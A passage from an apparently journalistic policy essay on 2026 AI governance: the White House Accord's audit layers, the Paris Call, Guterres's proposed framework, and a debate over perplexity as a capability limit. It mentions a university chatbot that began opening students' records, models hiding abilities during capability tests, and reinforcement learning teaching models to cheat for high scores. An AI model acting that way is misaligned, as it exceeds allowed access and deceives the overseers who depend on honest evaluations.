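1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, both in training and in use. They cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that enter other systems "in unintended ways".
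2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

The third layer goes beyond the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, in which companies promised to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate". An auditor who examines the controls throughout training would also have some of the earlier access that Apollo Research wanted.

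But each company chooses and pays its own auditor. Companies hire their financial auditors too, but American law requires publicly traded companies to publish audited accounts, and a public board inspects the auditors. As Görgen points out, no public authority will receive the AI auditors' reports or be able to impose sanctions. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that companies should police themselves. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a violation would have "consequences" but did not specify them.

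Amodei called the accord "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as the companies taking responsibility (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The text allows for laws later. An existing California law might also help enforce the promises, since a company that included them in the safety framework the law requires it to publish could face a penalty for breaking them.

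The accord initially had no deadlines. On 3 December the White House announced several after officials met the six companies. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will introduce its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

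The public can easily check whether a company has announced a plan or disclosed that it hired an auditor, but the quality of the audit is much harder to judge. Stan (2026) noted on 6 December, in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, that the commitments remain voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still release its next model before the first audit was complete.

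The largest developers are also planning a standards body of their own. According to Görgen, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have met since July to prepare a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its tasks would include deciding how companies report incidents. The people involved understand the technology better than most officials do, but Görgen objects to letting companies that were slow to disclose their own incidents write the rules on disclosure. Nobody has said how the body would relate to the accord.

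### Two doubts in October

Vadim Kozyulin, a political scientist at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thought an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is so hard to control. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026), he said that anyone calling for a comprehensive ban must explain how to verify it, which he considered practically impossible for technical reasons. The most advanced work may be secret, and AI has a huge number of users. It often has both civilian and military uses, spreads quickly and can be built into many other systems. He also considered the Pentagon's attitude important, because American officers know how hard fast-moving AI would be to control.

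His argument, like Koonin's, is stronger when applied to copies of finished models than to the training of new ones in large data centres. It barely applies to Chesterman and Hall's agency, which would not have to verify a ban.

In July, the Vatican and more than 200 Nobel laureates called for a global slowdown. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies later asked the American government to prepare a way to pause if necessary. After these calls, the AI auditor Anna August (2026) wrote in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* that she doubted a pause would happen, since no company or country can risk stopping first.

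She proposed three legal duties that would not slow anyone down. Developers would register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by a fixed deadline, and give independent auditors access to their test environments as well as their released products. Her example is a university chatbot meant to answer general questions about things like the academic calendar. During an audit, she found that it had begun opening students' personal records. The engineers fixed the fault but made no official record, and no rule required one. The EU's duty to report serious incidents would not have applied either, because the chatbot was not a high-risk system and had done no harm.

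A register of such near misses would help other developers look for the same fault. But a country would still need some power to intervene if a developer reported a fault promptly and then released the model anyway.

### The Paris Call and Guterres's deadline

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They committed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

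Shared alerts could be useful, since Australia had waited weeks that summer to learn of an intrusion into its health system. But developers were by now choosing among overlapping sets of promises. OpenAI and Anthropic had joined both the White House Accord and the Paris Call. Google and Meta had joined only the accord, and Microsoft only the call, so each of those three had just one set of promises to keep.

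Two weeks later, at an AI safety summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, Guterres asked governments to develop a global framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight". The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026), an AFP news report, described international regulation as "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead. Guterres suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing system and basic oversight requirements. He also wanted countries to be more open about serious incidents and near misses, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

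The summit's own appeal was mainly for money and equipment. Its participants urged governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in poorer countries, and proposed that countries share regional pools of AI chips. This might eventually help a country like Kenya run tests itself instead of supplying tasks for others to run.

Guterres told the Security Council on 24 November that countries should agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to "evaluate and verify risks", and that companies must also be accountable, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These proposals go further than testing. Only member states can create the framework. Guterres's term ends with the year, so his successor, whom the UN had not yet chosen when he spoke, would have to persuade them to meet the deadline.

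| Commitment or proposal | Who is bound | Who checks | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi declaration | No one legally; 88 countries and organisations endorsed it | No inspectors | No penalty |
| White House Accord | Six companies, by their word | Auditors they hire and their own boards | The company fixes the fault; no set penalty |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies, by their word | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | No announced penalty |
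| Chesterman and Hall's agency | Members that choose to join | Common tests and reports that the agency supports | No penalty in their outline |
| Guterres's framework | States still have to decide | Independent overseers | States still have to decide |
| California's lawsuit | OpenAI | A court | Whatever the court orders, if California wins |

### A limit on how well a model predicts

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and further advances would require stronger safety measures, according to webindia123's *I love people more* (2026). Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how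 much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

OpenAI's 2023 proposal had not said how to measure capability. This time the company suggested a yardstick, which came from its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The measure is perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model reads a text piece by piece and gives each possible next piece a probability. For a text of *N* pieces:

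perplexity = (1 ÷ the probability the model gave to the whole text)^(1/*N*)

If a model gives the first piece of a two-piece text a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.125, the whole text has a probability of 0.0625 and the perplexity is (1 ÷ 0.0625)^(1/2) = 4. The model is about as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely options each time. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would set a minimum perplexity for developers' models.

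Perplexity could serve an AI agreement in some of the ways the significant quantity serves the IAEA. It gives a single figure for a model's general ability, so nobody has to guess which dangerous skill to test first.

Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with others on the problem, but objected to using perplexity as the measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily manipulate it, and that a limit on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

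The first and third objections are closely related. Developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to make it better at tasks such as writing software. The second stage can make a model much more useful, and more dangerous, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company that had reached the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and use its computing power for reinforcement learning instead. If this training also teaches models to cheat for a high score, the limit might make the systems less safe.

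Manipulation is possible because a company would want its model to look worse than it is. It could train the model to predict the test text badly while keeping its other abilities, much as a model might hide an ability during a dangerous-capability test. Even honest companies could get figures that are not comparable, because their models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 100 pieces and has a perplexity of 16, while another splits it into 200 pieces and has a perplexity of 4. The second looks far better, but both gave the whole passage the same probability:

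(1/16)¹⁰⁰ = (1/4)²⁰⁰ = (1/2)⁴⁰⁰

An agreement could solve this by measuring predictions per character instead of per piece. Manipulation is a harder problem, because inspectors would need a test text that no developer had seen and would have to confirm that the model they received was the one the company actually used. Checking perplexity also requires access to the model itself, which companies guard more closely than almost anything else they own, whereas counting the operations in a training run requires access to the chips.
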